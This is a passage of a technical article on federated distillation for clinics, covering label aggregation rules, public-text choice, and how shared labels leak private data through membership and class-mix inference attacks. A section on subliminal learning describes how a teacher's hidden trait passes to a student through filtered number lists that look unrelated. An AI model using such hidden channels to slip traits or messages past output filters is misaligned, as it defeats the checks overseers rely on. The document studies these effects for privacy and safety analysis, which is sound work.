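$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \Big(-\sum_j y_{i,j}\log p_j\Big) = -\sum_j \bar y_j \log p_j.$$

Training the student on the average gives the same loss as training it on all five clinics' labels separately. Hiding which clinic gave which label, by showing the federator only the sum, therefore need not reduce accuracy.

Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data*, instead minimise the squared difference between the student's logits and the averaged ones, which approximates the KL loss at a very high temperature. This gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones.

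### One round or several

Most systems repeat the exchange over several rounds, as FedMD did. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) describes a variant without a federator, in which two participants at a time exchange predictions. By 2023, methods such as FedID had applied federated distillation to large pretrained language models.

Systems differ in what they send back to clients. FedMD returns the average. Xiao and Liu first train the federator's student on the average, then return the student's predictions on the public set. Abourayya and colleagues return the consensus hard labels, which each client adds to its private data as training examples. Their method produces no federator's model, only client models whose predictions gradually come to agree.

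In the clinic example, the authority stops after one round. Whether this lowers accuracy seems to depend on whether the models start out pretrained. Abourayya and colleagues trained image classifiers with five clients and compared their repeated exchange with PATE, an older method in which the clients finish training and vote once on the public images, and a student learns only from those votes. They also measured a client that trained alone.

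| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | Chest X-rays | Brain scans | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client alone | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Student trained once on the votes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Clients exchanging labels repeatedly | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Repeated exchange did best on every dataset, and on two of them the one-shot student did worse than a client that trained alone. The clients in the last row also trained on their private images, which the student never saw, so the gap between them and the student doesn't measure the effect of extra rounds alone. The CIFAR-10 clients needed about 700 rounds to converge.

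With pretrained language models, extra rounds helped much less. In Xiao and Liu's experiments, most methods scored best after five rounds and then slowly got worse up to round 20. A method that distilled only once had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.8. That was higher than all three of the older methods that ran for five rounds, and 1.2 points below the best new one. In Dubey and Huo's test, the student trained on full-precision logits reached its best perplexity, about 40.4, in the first or second round and worsened to 43.6 by the fifth. Perplexity did not rise this way with weight averaging. A model trained on all the pooled data also got worse with more rounds, so at least part of the problem is probably overfitting.

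Federators can also reduce the swings between rounds by keeping a moving average of the server's model. Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir (2026) do this in *FedEMA-Distill* and report better accuracy and stability on uneven data in image and text tasks. This helps only groups that want many rounds. For fine-tuned language models, stopping after one round seems to lose little accuracy, and it gives a curious federator one table per clinic to study instead of five or twenty.

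### Unequal weights and other rules

Plain averaging gives a clinic with 200 messages the same weight as one with 20,000. Weighting by data size corrects this, but it lets a large client determine the label. If clinic 3 held 60% of all messages and the others 10% each, the label for the rash question would change to symptoms, with 0.49 against 0.31.

Xiao and Liu compared several rules for combining predictions on Amazon product reviews. Five clients each held reviews of one kind of product (automotive, baby, clothing, health or sport) and fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify sentiment. The public set was made up of 20% of each client's reviews, set aside without labels. Plain averaging of predictions, which their tables call "FedAvg" although the clients share no model weights, scored 79.1 F1. A model trained on all the data pooled together scored 86.4. Three older methods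 that weight clients by data size scored 77.4, 79.1 and 80.8, so weighting by size didn't consistently help.

Their own rule weights client $k$ in proportion to $e^{-\beta l_k}$, where $l_k$ is the client's training loss and $\beta = 5$, so clients whose models fit their data better count for more. It scored 82.0. They also asked GPT-4 to set the weights from each client's losses, scores and predictions, which scored 81.9 and required sending those figures to an outside company.

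Nearly all of the gain over plain averaging came from clothing reviews, where the score rose from 80.5 to 89.3. Clothing makes up about a third of the data, so that rise is enough to account for the whole 2.9-point improvement. On health reviews the score fell from 77.1 to 74.7. The rule seems to have given the clothing client more influence. On a second test set drawn from all the domains, the gain shrank to 0.4 points (78.0 against 77.6). The model trained on pooled data scored 76.7 on that set, below plain averaging, so differences of about a point mean little.

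Training loss is also a flawed measure, because a low loss can simply mean that most of a client's data belong to one class. Suppose 95% of the messages at the repeat-prescription clinic concern medication. A model that ignores the text and always predicts the class frequencies has a loss of 0.25 there, but 1.39 at a clinic with four equally common classes. The formula would then give the prescription clinic almost 300 times the weight of the other one, even though neither model had learned anything from the messages.

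When clients disagree, the average of their labels is flat, and the student learns little from it. Some methods therefore sharpen the average, for example by dividing its logarithms by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. At $T = 0.5$, the rash label becomes 0.73, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.03. The method in Xiao and Liu's comparison that similarly reduces entropy, and also weights by size, scored 79.1, the same as plain averaging.

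A more drastic rule uses only one client's labels for each text. *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied it with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model at the server and four different models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters at the clients. For each public text, the server uses the logits of the client with the lowest loss on that text, but only if that loss is below its own model's. The clients' models split text into tokens differently, so the server maps each token to the most similarly spelled one in its own vocabulary. For example, "util" and "ize" in one model correspond to "utilize" in another.

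On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score of the server's model rose from 70.1% to 85.0%, against 87.6% for a model trained on all the data pooled together. On a set of common-sense questions, it rose from 39.5% to 71.8%. The server needs the correct answer to a public text to compute a loss on it, and in this experiment it also trained on those answers. Fan and colleagues did not test a server that trains on the public set alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from that training.

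One of their comparisons suggests that the clients contributed little. With four identical 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA2 clients, the server reached 68.8%, 46.2% and 74.9% on three question sets, and with just one it reached 69.0%, 45.9% and 74.8%. If the gains came from the clients' private knowledge, three more clients should have made some difference. The clinics could not use this rule in any case, since nobody has sorted their public questions.

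### Clients that have never seen a class

Averaging works badly when most clients lack a class. Suppose only clinic 2 handles billing, and a public question asks why the clinic charged twice for the same visit. Clinic 2 gives billing a probability of 0.90 and appointment 0.05. The other four know only the other classes, and each gives appointment 0.60 and billing 0.05. The average is 0.49 for appointment and 0.22 for billing, and the majority vote is appointment by four to one. Both methods mislabel the question, even though clinic 2 labeled it correctly.

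Abourayya and colleagues measured this on FashionMNIST with ten clients. When half of the data was spread almost evenly over the clients and the other half very unevenly, their majority vote reached 79.1% and weight averaging 79.5%. When all of the data was spread so unevenly that each client saw only a few classes, the vote reached only 62.5% and averaging soft labels 55.8%, while weight averaging reached 73.5%.

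They fixed the vote by requiring a qualified majority of 90%. The server keeps a consensus label only if at least nine of ten clients agree, and otherwise drops the example for that round. This brought accuracy back up to 73.6%. At first the server dropped most of the public images, but the clients learned from the few that remained, and after a few rounds they agreed on almost all the public images. With milder unevenness the rule didn't help, because it dropped images whose labels were already good enough.

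That recovery depends on repeated rounds. In the one-shot clinic procedure, the authority never reconsiders a dropped question. With five clinics, a 90% agreement threshold requires all five to agree, so the authority would drop both the rash question and the billing question. Its model would then learn about billing only from questions on which the four other clinics happened to guess right.

*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) adds an "unknown" entry to each client's label vector, so that a client can indicate that it doesn't know the answer. The server weights each client's answer to a text by one minus the probability it gave to "unknown", averages the answers, deletes the "unknown" entry and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the four clinics without billing data put 0.90 on "unknown" and shrink their other probabilities to a tenth. Each of them then gets a weight of 0.1, while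 clinic 2 gets a weight of 1, and the combined label gives billing a probability of 0.87.

Getting a model to say "unknown" takes some extra training. A client first trains on its own labelled images. It then gives each public image a label that splits the probability between its best guess and "unknown", and trains again on both sets. The share for the best guess is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{w_l - w_x}{w_l + w_u}.$$

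Here $w_l$ is the entropy of the model's prediction on a single-colour image, which is low if the model favours a few classes whatever the input. The term $w_x$ is the entropy of its prediction on the image being labelled, capped at $w_l$, and $w_u$ grows with the number of classes the client has little data on. Confident predictions from clients with broad data get the most weight.

In the extreme case, a client holds one class out of ten and its model always answers with that class. Then $w_l$ is about 0.009 and $w_u$ is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.4%. The client labels almost every public image "unknown", even those that show its own class, and learns to recognise the class from its private images. In effect, the server combines ten single-class detectors.

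On CIFAR-10 with one class per client, FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while none of the fifteen other methods got above 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When classes were only mildly uneven across clients, FedCC reached 74.7%, and some weight-averaging methods did slightly better, at about 76%.

This result doesn't transfer directly to the clinics, for two reasons. Ye and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a blank image has no obvious counterpart in text, although an empty or meaningless message might work. Their clients also send their finished models to the server, which combines all ten models' predictions to answer each test question, so the 67.3% is the accuracy of the ten models combined. The authority could instead train a student on the corrected averages and let the clinics keep their models, but the experiments don't show how much accuracy would be lost.

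Missing classes probably harm pretrained language models less in some tasks than in others. If a clinic attaches a new output layer to the model and never trains it on billing messages, the model will learn to give billing almost no probability, even if its pretraining covered invoices. Next-word prediction avoids this problem because every client starts with an output layer already trained on the whole vocabulary. When Dubey and Huo gave each of four clients a different mix of Wikipedia topics, the student's perplexity rose by only 0.91 compared with a random split. Differences in text between clients therefore seem to do much less damage than missing classes, at least for GPT-2 on one corpus.

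### The choice of public texts

The accuracy of Abourayya and colleagues' image classifiers fell from 77% to 65% when the public images were drawn at random from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. Milder mismatches reduced accuracy less. It was 74% and then 72% as the mix of classes in a public set drawn from CIFAR-10 became less even, and 71% when the public images showed related things from CIFAR-100, such as wolves instead of dogs and buses instead of cars.

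A client that trained alone in their main experiment reached 73%. Only the mildest mismatch left the clients better off than training alone, and random CIFAR-100 images left them eight points worse off. The exact break-even point is uncertain because the two experiments compared here used slightly different public sets (8,500 and 10,000 images). Still, a poorly matched public set can evidently do harm, because the clients train on the wrong labels it produces.

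More public data can make up for irrelevant contexts in the public set, but only if the set also includes relevant ones. Dubey and Huo tested this in a simulation with a small artificial language model. When three quarters of the 256 public contexts were irrelevant, the student's error rose by 22.5%. Using four times as many contexts brought the error back to within half a percent of its original value, which makes sense because the larger set contained 256 relevant contexts. Their theory assumes that every context the finished model will meet has some chance of appearing in the public set. Random CIFAR-100 images break that assumption because none of them shows a CIFAR-10 class, so adding more of them would probably not help much.

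For the clinics, this suggests that a large set of mixed health questions is safer than a small set that leaves out a topic. If no public question mentions billing, the student can't learn about billing from the labels, however well the clinics know the subject.

How much a mismatch between public and private texts lowers accuracy on real text remains an open question, because the language-model experiments above mostly avoided one. Dubey and Huo took their public texts from the same Wikipedia corpus as the private ones, Xiao and Liu took theirs from the clients' own product reviews, and Abourayya and colleagues split each of their text collections into private and public parts. The accuracies they report are close to the best case. A health authority that labels general health questions and then sorts real patient messages, with their abbreviations, typing errors and references to earlier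 visits, should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

A well-matched public set can be small. Abourayya and colleagues found that, on chest X-rays with 100 private images, 100 public images were enough to perform as well as weight averaging, and 1,000 came close to training on all the data in one place.

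## Why labels on public text carry traces of private data

A clinic's labels depend on every patient message the clinic trained its model on, even though they contain none of those messages. Each message changed the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights to answer the public questions. For small training steps, a short calculation approximates the size of this dependence.

### From a private message to a public label

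Take a model with a single logit $f$, which decides only whether a message describes symptoms. A clinic trains it on a private message $\xi_t$ with label $y_t$, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under the cross-entropy loss, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\theta_t - \theta_{t-1} = \eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,\nabla f(\xi_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of "yes" before the step. The gradient $\nabla f(\xi_t)$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the logit rises as that weight rises. Now take a public text $x$ that the step did not use. If the step is small, the logit of $x$ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

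$$f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx \eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,K(x,\xi_t), \qquad K(x,\xi) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(\xi).$$

The quantity $K$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the model treats two texts. It is large when the same weights drive both logits. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this formula describes language models. If the gradients stay close to those of the base model throughout training, the steps simply add up:

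$$f(x;\theta_T) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx \eta\sum_t (y_t - p_t)\,K(x,\xi_t).$$

The change in a public label is a sum over private messages, each weighted by its similarity to the public text and by the model's error on that message. If the model gives a message's correct class 99% probability, the error is 0.01 and the message barely changes the label. At 10% probability, the error is 0.9, which is ninety times as large. Unusual messages should therefore be the most exposed.

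With four classes, the same calculation applies to each logit. Suppose a clinic trains only the output layer, which starts at zero, so every class has a probability of 0.25. One step on the message about a tight chest, filed under symptoms, raises a public question's symptoms logit by $0.75\,\eta K$ and lowers its other three logits by $0.25\,\eta K$ each. For "Can new tablets make you dizzy?", if $\eta K$ is 0.8, the probability of symptoms rises to 0.43. For "Can I pay by card?", if $\eta K$ is 0.1, it rises only to 0.27.

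The federator has the base model, so it can isolate this change by running that model on the public set and subtracting its logits from the clinic's. Soft labels work as well as logits here. If each clinic attaches its own randomly initialised output layer, the federator does not know the exact starting point. The average of the other four clinics' labels would probably be a usable substitute, because whatever all five clinics share is not specific to one of them.

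### The smallest case

A logistic model with two weights needs no approximation because its logit, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is linear in the weights. The logit's gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so $K$ is the dot product of two inputs. The weights start at zero, and the model takes one step of size 1 on the private record $(1, 2)$ with label 1. It initially gives the label a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the new weights are $0.5 \times (1, 2) = (0.5, 1)$.

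The federator never sees the record or the weights. It asks for logits on two public inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and gets 0.5 and 1. The second logit is twice the first, so the record's second entry must be twice its first, which reveals the record up to scale. If the federator also knows the label, the step size and that the clinic took one step on one record, it can work out the scaling factor, 0.5, and divide the logits by it to recover the record exactly.

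Records are harder to recover when a training step uses more than one. Suppose the same step also uses the record $(3, -1)$ with label 0, which adds $(-1.5, 0.5)$. The weights are now $(-1, 1.5)$, but the single record $(-2, 3)$ with label 1 would have produced the same result, so the federator can no longer tell which records the clinic holds. A language model has millions of weights, so the contributions of different records overlap much less than they do with two weights, though the federator sees them only through the labels on the public texts.

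Hard labels reveal less. On the two public inputs above, they show only that both logits are positive, which is true of any record with label 1 and two positive entries. More public inputs would narrow the range of possible records. For example, the model labels $(1, -0.4)$ positive, with a logit of 0.1, and $(1, -0.6)$ negative, with a logit of −0.1. From these two hard labels the federator learns that the record's second entry is between 1.67 and 2.5 times its first. It can never learn the record's scale from hard labels, because doubling the weights changes none of them.

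### Where the approximation fails

The formula relies on the weights changing little, which is often untrue in real fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They counted the formula as valid if, among other conditions, the linear version recovered at least half of the gain from fine-tuning. Only eight tasks consistently passed this lenient test.

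The failures matter for the clinics. Malladi and colleagues got their good results by phrasing each task as a fill-in-the-blank question, which uses the output layer from pretraining. With a new classifier layer, predictions from the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap had been three. AG News, the task most like the clinics', sorts news items into four topics. It passed under plain gradient descent but failed under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the larger learning rate that gave the best accuracy. They derive a separate formula for early training with Adam, which replaces each gradient entry with its sign.

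They prove that if full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent follows the formula, LoRA at a high enough rank does too, with nearly the same similarities. The proof does not cover Adam.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) compared a RoBERTa-base model, fine-tuned using LoRA and a variant of Adam, with its linear approximation on film-review sentiment, a two-class task. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54. A 50/50 prediction has a divergence of 0.69 from a certain label, so the linear model approximated the fine-tuned one poorly. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model reduced the divergence to 0.32 but also reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Milder penalties barely reduced the divergence, and some slightly increased it.

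The formula therefore explains why traces exist and which records should leave the largest ones, but it can't be used to read messages out of a normally trained model. The labels are no safer when the formula fails, because a model that has moved far from its starting point still depends on its private data, just in a way that is harder to write down. Long training at a high learning rate probably makes memorisation worse.

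### A small message can still give away a secret

The number of labels and classes limits how much the labels can reveal, whatever the model does. A hard label over four classes holds at most two bits, so 10,000 of them hold at most 20,000 bits. A private message of 100 tokens takes about 1,500 bits if the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so the labels could hold at most 13 such messages without compression, too few for any attack to reconstruct a clinic's files.

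In practice the limit is lower, because the federator can predict many of the labels from the base model. If it predicts 90% of them correctly, and the remaining 10% are spread evenly over the other three classes, the labels hold about 6,300 bits of new information.

However, this protects only large secrets, and many secrets that matter are small. It takes only one bit to reveal whether a patient's message is in the clinic's files. Suppose the federator has 10,000 candidate messages and knows that 100 of them come from the clinic. Identifying those 100 takes about 800 bits, or 4% of the limit. It also takes only one bit to reveal whether a clinic treats addiction, and every label on a related question can add evidence.

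Weak evidence of this kind adds up. Suppose that training on a certain message raises the chance of a "symptoms" label from 20% to 30% on each of 100 similar public questions, and that the labels are independent. From one label, the federator can guess correctly whether the message was in the private data 55% of the time. If it counts the "symptoms" labels on all 100 questions and guesses that the message was there when it finds 25 or more, it is right about 88% of the time. Real labels from one model are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a message's small size clearly does not protect it.

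### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning show that labels can pass on a model's traits even when they look unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student, which starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal after training, the student names cats far more often than before.

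Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base model named cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, and the student did so in 91.1%. A control student, trained on number lists from a teacher without the instruction, named cats in 2.9%, so training on number lists alone did not cause the increase.

Cloud and colleagues also devised a cleaner experiment, in which the student learns from outputs unrelated to the task. The teacher is a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that are left untrained. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to reproduce the extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. In the version by Li and colleagues, the student recognised 75.2% of real digits, against 8.4% with no distillation.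 It still reached 73.1% when only the layers shared by both sets of outputs could change, and stayed at 8.4% when those layers were frozen, so the transfer happened through the shared layers.

The two-weight model shows how labels on public inputs can carry traces of private data. Suppose a student starts with both weights at zero and learns only the teacher's logit of 0.5 on the public input $(1, 0)$. Its weights become $(0.5, 0)$, which raises its probability for the correct label on the private record $(1, 2)$ from 0.50 to 0.62, although it never saw the record. The teacher's probability is 0.92.

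The general argument uses the same linear approximation as before. Suppose fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by $\delta$, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient for a public text $x$. On that text the teacher's logit exceeds the student's by about $g(x)\cdot\delta$. A student that takes a small step to close this gap changes its weights by $\eta\,(g(x)\cdot\delta)\,g(x)$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

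$$\eta\,\big(g(x)\cdot\delta\big)^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the public text is about, and $\delta$ contains everything the teacher learned from its private data. This guarantee covers one small step from a shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that during longer training on the digit task, the overlap stays weak but positive throughout and helps cause the transfer.

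This transfer is not very surprising with soft labels. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and treats transfer through hard labels, where the student sees only the tokens the teacher produced, as the more puzzling case. The federator's model starts from the same base as the clinics' models and trains on soft labels, so it is well placed to pick up more than the sorting task.

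### Shared weights or LoRA?

In 2026 researchers disagreed about which conditions the effect needs, including whether teacher and student must share starting weights. With different starting weights, the digit student of Li and colleagues reached only 9.5%, no better than guessing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect by a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. The instruction to love cats acts on the teacher roughly like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. The vector's effect on number lists is specific to one model, so lists from another model don't teach it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer stronger, which suggests that it works through accidental connections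 in one particular set of weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer even between models that share neither starting weights nor training data. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
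|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but the typical effect nearly vanishes without it. With soft labels, however, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But a soft label over a whole vocabulary includes the probabilities of animal names, so it can reveal the preference directly. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one, while some transfer between copies of the same model survived. The transfer of preferences through unrelated outputs does seem to depend mostly on a shared starting point.

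The other dispute is about LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaks at a middle LoRA rank and disappears under full fine-tuning. They also found the effect fragile, as one student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% with an empty one. The base model named wolves in 8.9%. Blank and colleagues likewise saw the effect only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers such as Adam.

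Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, showed that much of this came from the training settings. Earlier studies had used one learning rate for all ranks, and the peak disappeared once Feng tuned it for each rank. High ranks and full fine-tuning learned nothing from 10,000 examples. With 250,000, every LoRA rank acquired the preference, and full fine-tuning came close as the number of examples approached a million. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, so LoRA is not the cause. It does, however, greatly reduce the number of examples a student needs.

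### Traits and records

Both disputes matter less for a curious federator, because they concern whether a student absorbs a trait from labels. The federator sees each clinic's labels directly and knows the base model, so it can compare the labels with the base model's outputs without training a student.

Most of these experiments also show nothing about individual records. The teacher usually has an instruction rather than private data, and the student picks up a general preference, which may not even be the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 traits in each category and found that another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. For example, a teacher told to like emerald raised its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random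 numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and in Pythia these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. A broad shift like this resembles a clinic's mix of classes more than one patient's message.

The traces also depend on the type of text. When Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher answer medical questions instead of continuing number lists, the student's rate fell from 90.8% to 34.3%. This doesn't show that health questions are a safe public set for clinics. A preference for cats has little to do with medicine, but private health messages closely resemble public health questions, and the formula above predicts the largest traces where texts are most alike.

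The evidence about records comes from *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025). A GPT-2 classifier, the teacher, was trained on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each sequence assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. Because the assignments followed no rule, the teacher could only memorise them. Student models were then trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested on the unseen rest, where random guessing would be 0.1% accurate.

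| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Soft labels on some records revealed how the teacher had memorised others. Behrens and Zdeborová found that, in small networks, some of this information was in the smallest entries of the soft labels, since setting those to zero lowered the score.

The effect has an exact explanation for logistic regression. A model with $d$ weights can memorise random yes-or-no labels for up to about $2d$ records, but its logits on $d$ independent inputs determine all its weights. With 1,600 weights and about 2,000 memorised records, a student that saw the logits for 1,600 of the records predicted at least 99% of the remaining 400 labels correctly. Logits on any 1,600 independent public inputs would determine the same weights, so the inputs don't have to be private. Attempts to copy a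 client's model through unrelated public data rely on the same reasoning.

These results have two limits. First, the tester supplied the held-out sequences, so only their class leaked, not their content. For a clinic, the equivalent would be the federator learning how staff sorted a message it already has. Second, GPT-2 labelled its own training records, whereas the clinics label public questions. A public question about tablets only loosely resembles a private message about tablets, so a single message should leave a weaker trace in the clinics' labels than these accuracies suggest.

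## Inferring a client's class mix and its training records from its labels

A table of 10,000 labels has ample capacity to encode both the mix of classes in a clinic's files and whether a particular patient's message is among them. Shi and colleagues, whose threat model came up earlier, built an attack to infer each and tested both attacks on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus. DS-FL sharpens the averaged label before returning it. In Cronus, clients send probabilities instead of logits, and the server's averaging rule limits the influence of outliers.

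None of the data was text. Ten clients trained classifiers on images from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a larger set with the same ten classes) or FashionMNIST, or on Purchase, a table of shopping records. A fifth of each dataset served as the public set, except in one series of runs that paired private CIFAR-10 images with public CIFAR-100 images. Shi and colleagues divided the classes among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. At $\alpha = 10$ all clients have similar mixes, at 1 the mixes differ clearly, and at 0.1 most clients hold mainly a few classes. They released their code, and the journal that published the paper lists the results as reproduced.

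### The class mix

A classifier that is unsure about an input leans towards the classes most common in its training data. In a pilot experiment, an image model was trained on far too many images of cats and trucks. On pictures of horses, it gave "horse" an average probability of 0.57, followed by "cat" at 0.22 and "truck" at 0.07.

The attack turns this bias into an estimate. The server picks a subset $S$ of the public set with equally many examples of each class and averages client $i$'s soft labels over it:

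$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} y_i(x).$$

Because $S$ is balanced, an unbiased model would give every class about the same average. Differences between the averages come from the model, and so mostly from its training data.

Suppose the repeat-prescription service belongs to the third clinic. The authority can't choose the public questions, but it can choose which rows of the table to average. It sorts the questions by the five clinics' averaged labels and takes 250 from each class. The third clinic's average answers to them might look like this:

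| Public questions about | Appointment | Billing | Symptoms | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Billing | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Symptoms | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Medication | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| **Estimated mix** | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| True mix of the clinic's files | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The estimate understates medication and overstates billing, but it still shows what kind of clinic this is. Its KL divergence from the true mix is 0.04, compared with 0.37 for a guess of equal shares. Shi and colleagues also found that the order of the classes was usually correct even when the estimated shares were inaccurate.

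On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, the attack's estimates of DS-FL clients' class mixes had an average KL divergence of 0.10 from the true mix, compared with 0.66 for a randomly drawn mix. The worst-estimated class was off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for the random mix. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the divergences were 0.11 for the attack and 1.93 for the random mix.

A random mix is a weak baseline, because guessing equal shares does better without seeing any labels. If a client's shares follow the Dirichlet distribution, the equal-shares guess has an expected divergence of about 0.53 at $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.05 at $\alpha = 10$. The attack therefore learns a great deal about clients with uneven data. At $\alpha = 10$, its divergence of 0.01 is a much smaller improvement over equal shares than over a random mix, which scored 0.42. When the public images came from CIFAR-100,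 the attack reached only 0.05 to 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$, no better than guessing equal shares. This does little to protect the clinics, because a client with a nearly even mix has little to hide.

The attack worked about equally well in every round, so a federator that collects labels only once can use it nearly as well as one that collects them repeatedly. Doubling the public set to 10,000 images reduced the divergence from 0.10 to 0.07, and training clients for six epochs (passes over the private data) per round instead of two reduced it from 0.15 to 0.09. The attack was less accurate against FedMD's clients than against the others on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, with a divergence of 0.17. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FedMD's initial training on labelled public data, a step that the clinics can't take.

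The attack may still work less well on the clinics' models than it did on the image models. If the third clinic's model classified every public question correctly and with full confidence, each class would average exactly 0.25 and the estimate would reveal nothing about the clinic's class mix. A CIFAR-10 client that trained alone at $\alpha = 1$ classified only 46% of test images correctly, which left much more room for bias in its averages. A fine-tuned language model should be far more accurate on four kinds of patient message, and its averages would then understate how uneven the clinic's files are.

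However, an accurate model can still reveal its clinic's class mix. Suppose the first and third clinics receive the same kinds of message within each class and both models have learned correct probabilities. Bayes' rule then determines how their answers differ. If 20% of the third clinic's messages concern appointments and 60% medication, while the first clinic has 30% and 20%, the third clinic's odds of medication over appointment are 4.5 times the first clinic's on every question. A federator could look for this constant shift in the logits, which would be clearest on ambiguous questions because their labels are far from 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues did not test this, and real models are rarely so well calibrated, but I would not count on accuracy to keep the mix private.

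Clients that share weights or gradients also reveal their class mix. *Whispers of Data*, a 2025 paper on that setting, presents an attack in which the attacker trains simulated clients and learns from them how a client's class mix affects its progress on each class. Shi and colleagues cite a gradient-based attack that reached a divergence of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.02 for their own attack in one setting. The set-ups differ, but sharing labels instead of gradients does not seem to protect the class mix much.

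### Testing for a single record

A membership test needs more than the client model's confidence, because some records are easy for every model. Any clinic's model will be almost certain that "Please renew my prescription" concerns medication, whether or not that message was in its training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason simple confidence thresholds wrongly flag so many records as training data.

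The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2022, corrects for this. It compares the target model with reference models that never trained on the record. The attacker takes the probability $p$ that each model gives to the record's true class and converts it to a score,

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

because these scores follow a bell curve fairly closely, while raw probabilities bunch up near 1. The attacker then fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the reference models' scores and computes

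$$\lambda = 1 - \Pr\big[Z > \phi(p_{\text{target}})\big], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

Suppose the authority wants to know whether the message about a tight chest and new tablets is in a clinic's files. The clinic's model gives "symptoms" a probability of 0.98, a score of 3.89. The reference models' scores have a mean of 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90, and a standard deviation of 0.6. The clinic's score is 2.8 standard deviations above that mean, so $\lambda$ is about 0.998. For the prescription request, the clinic's model might also give 0.98, but if the reference models' scores average 3.60, $\lambda$ is only 0.69, and the authority has no reason to suspect that the request is in the files.

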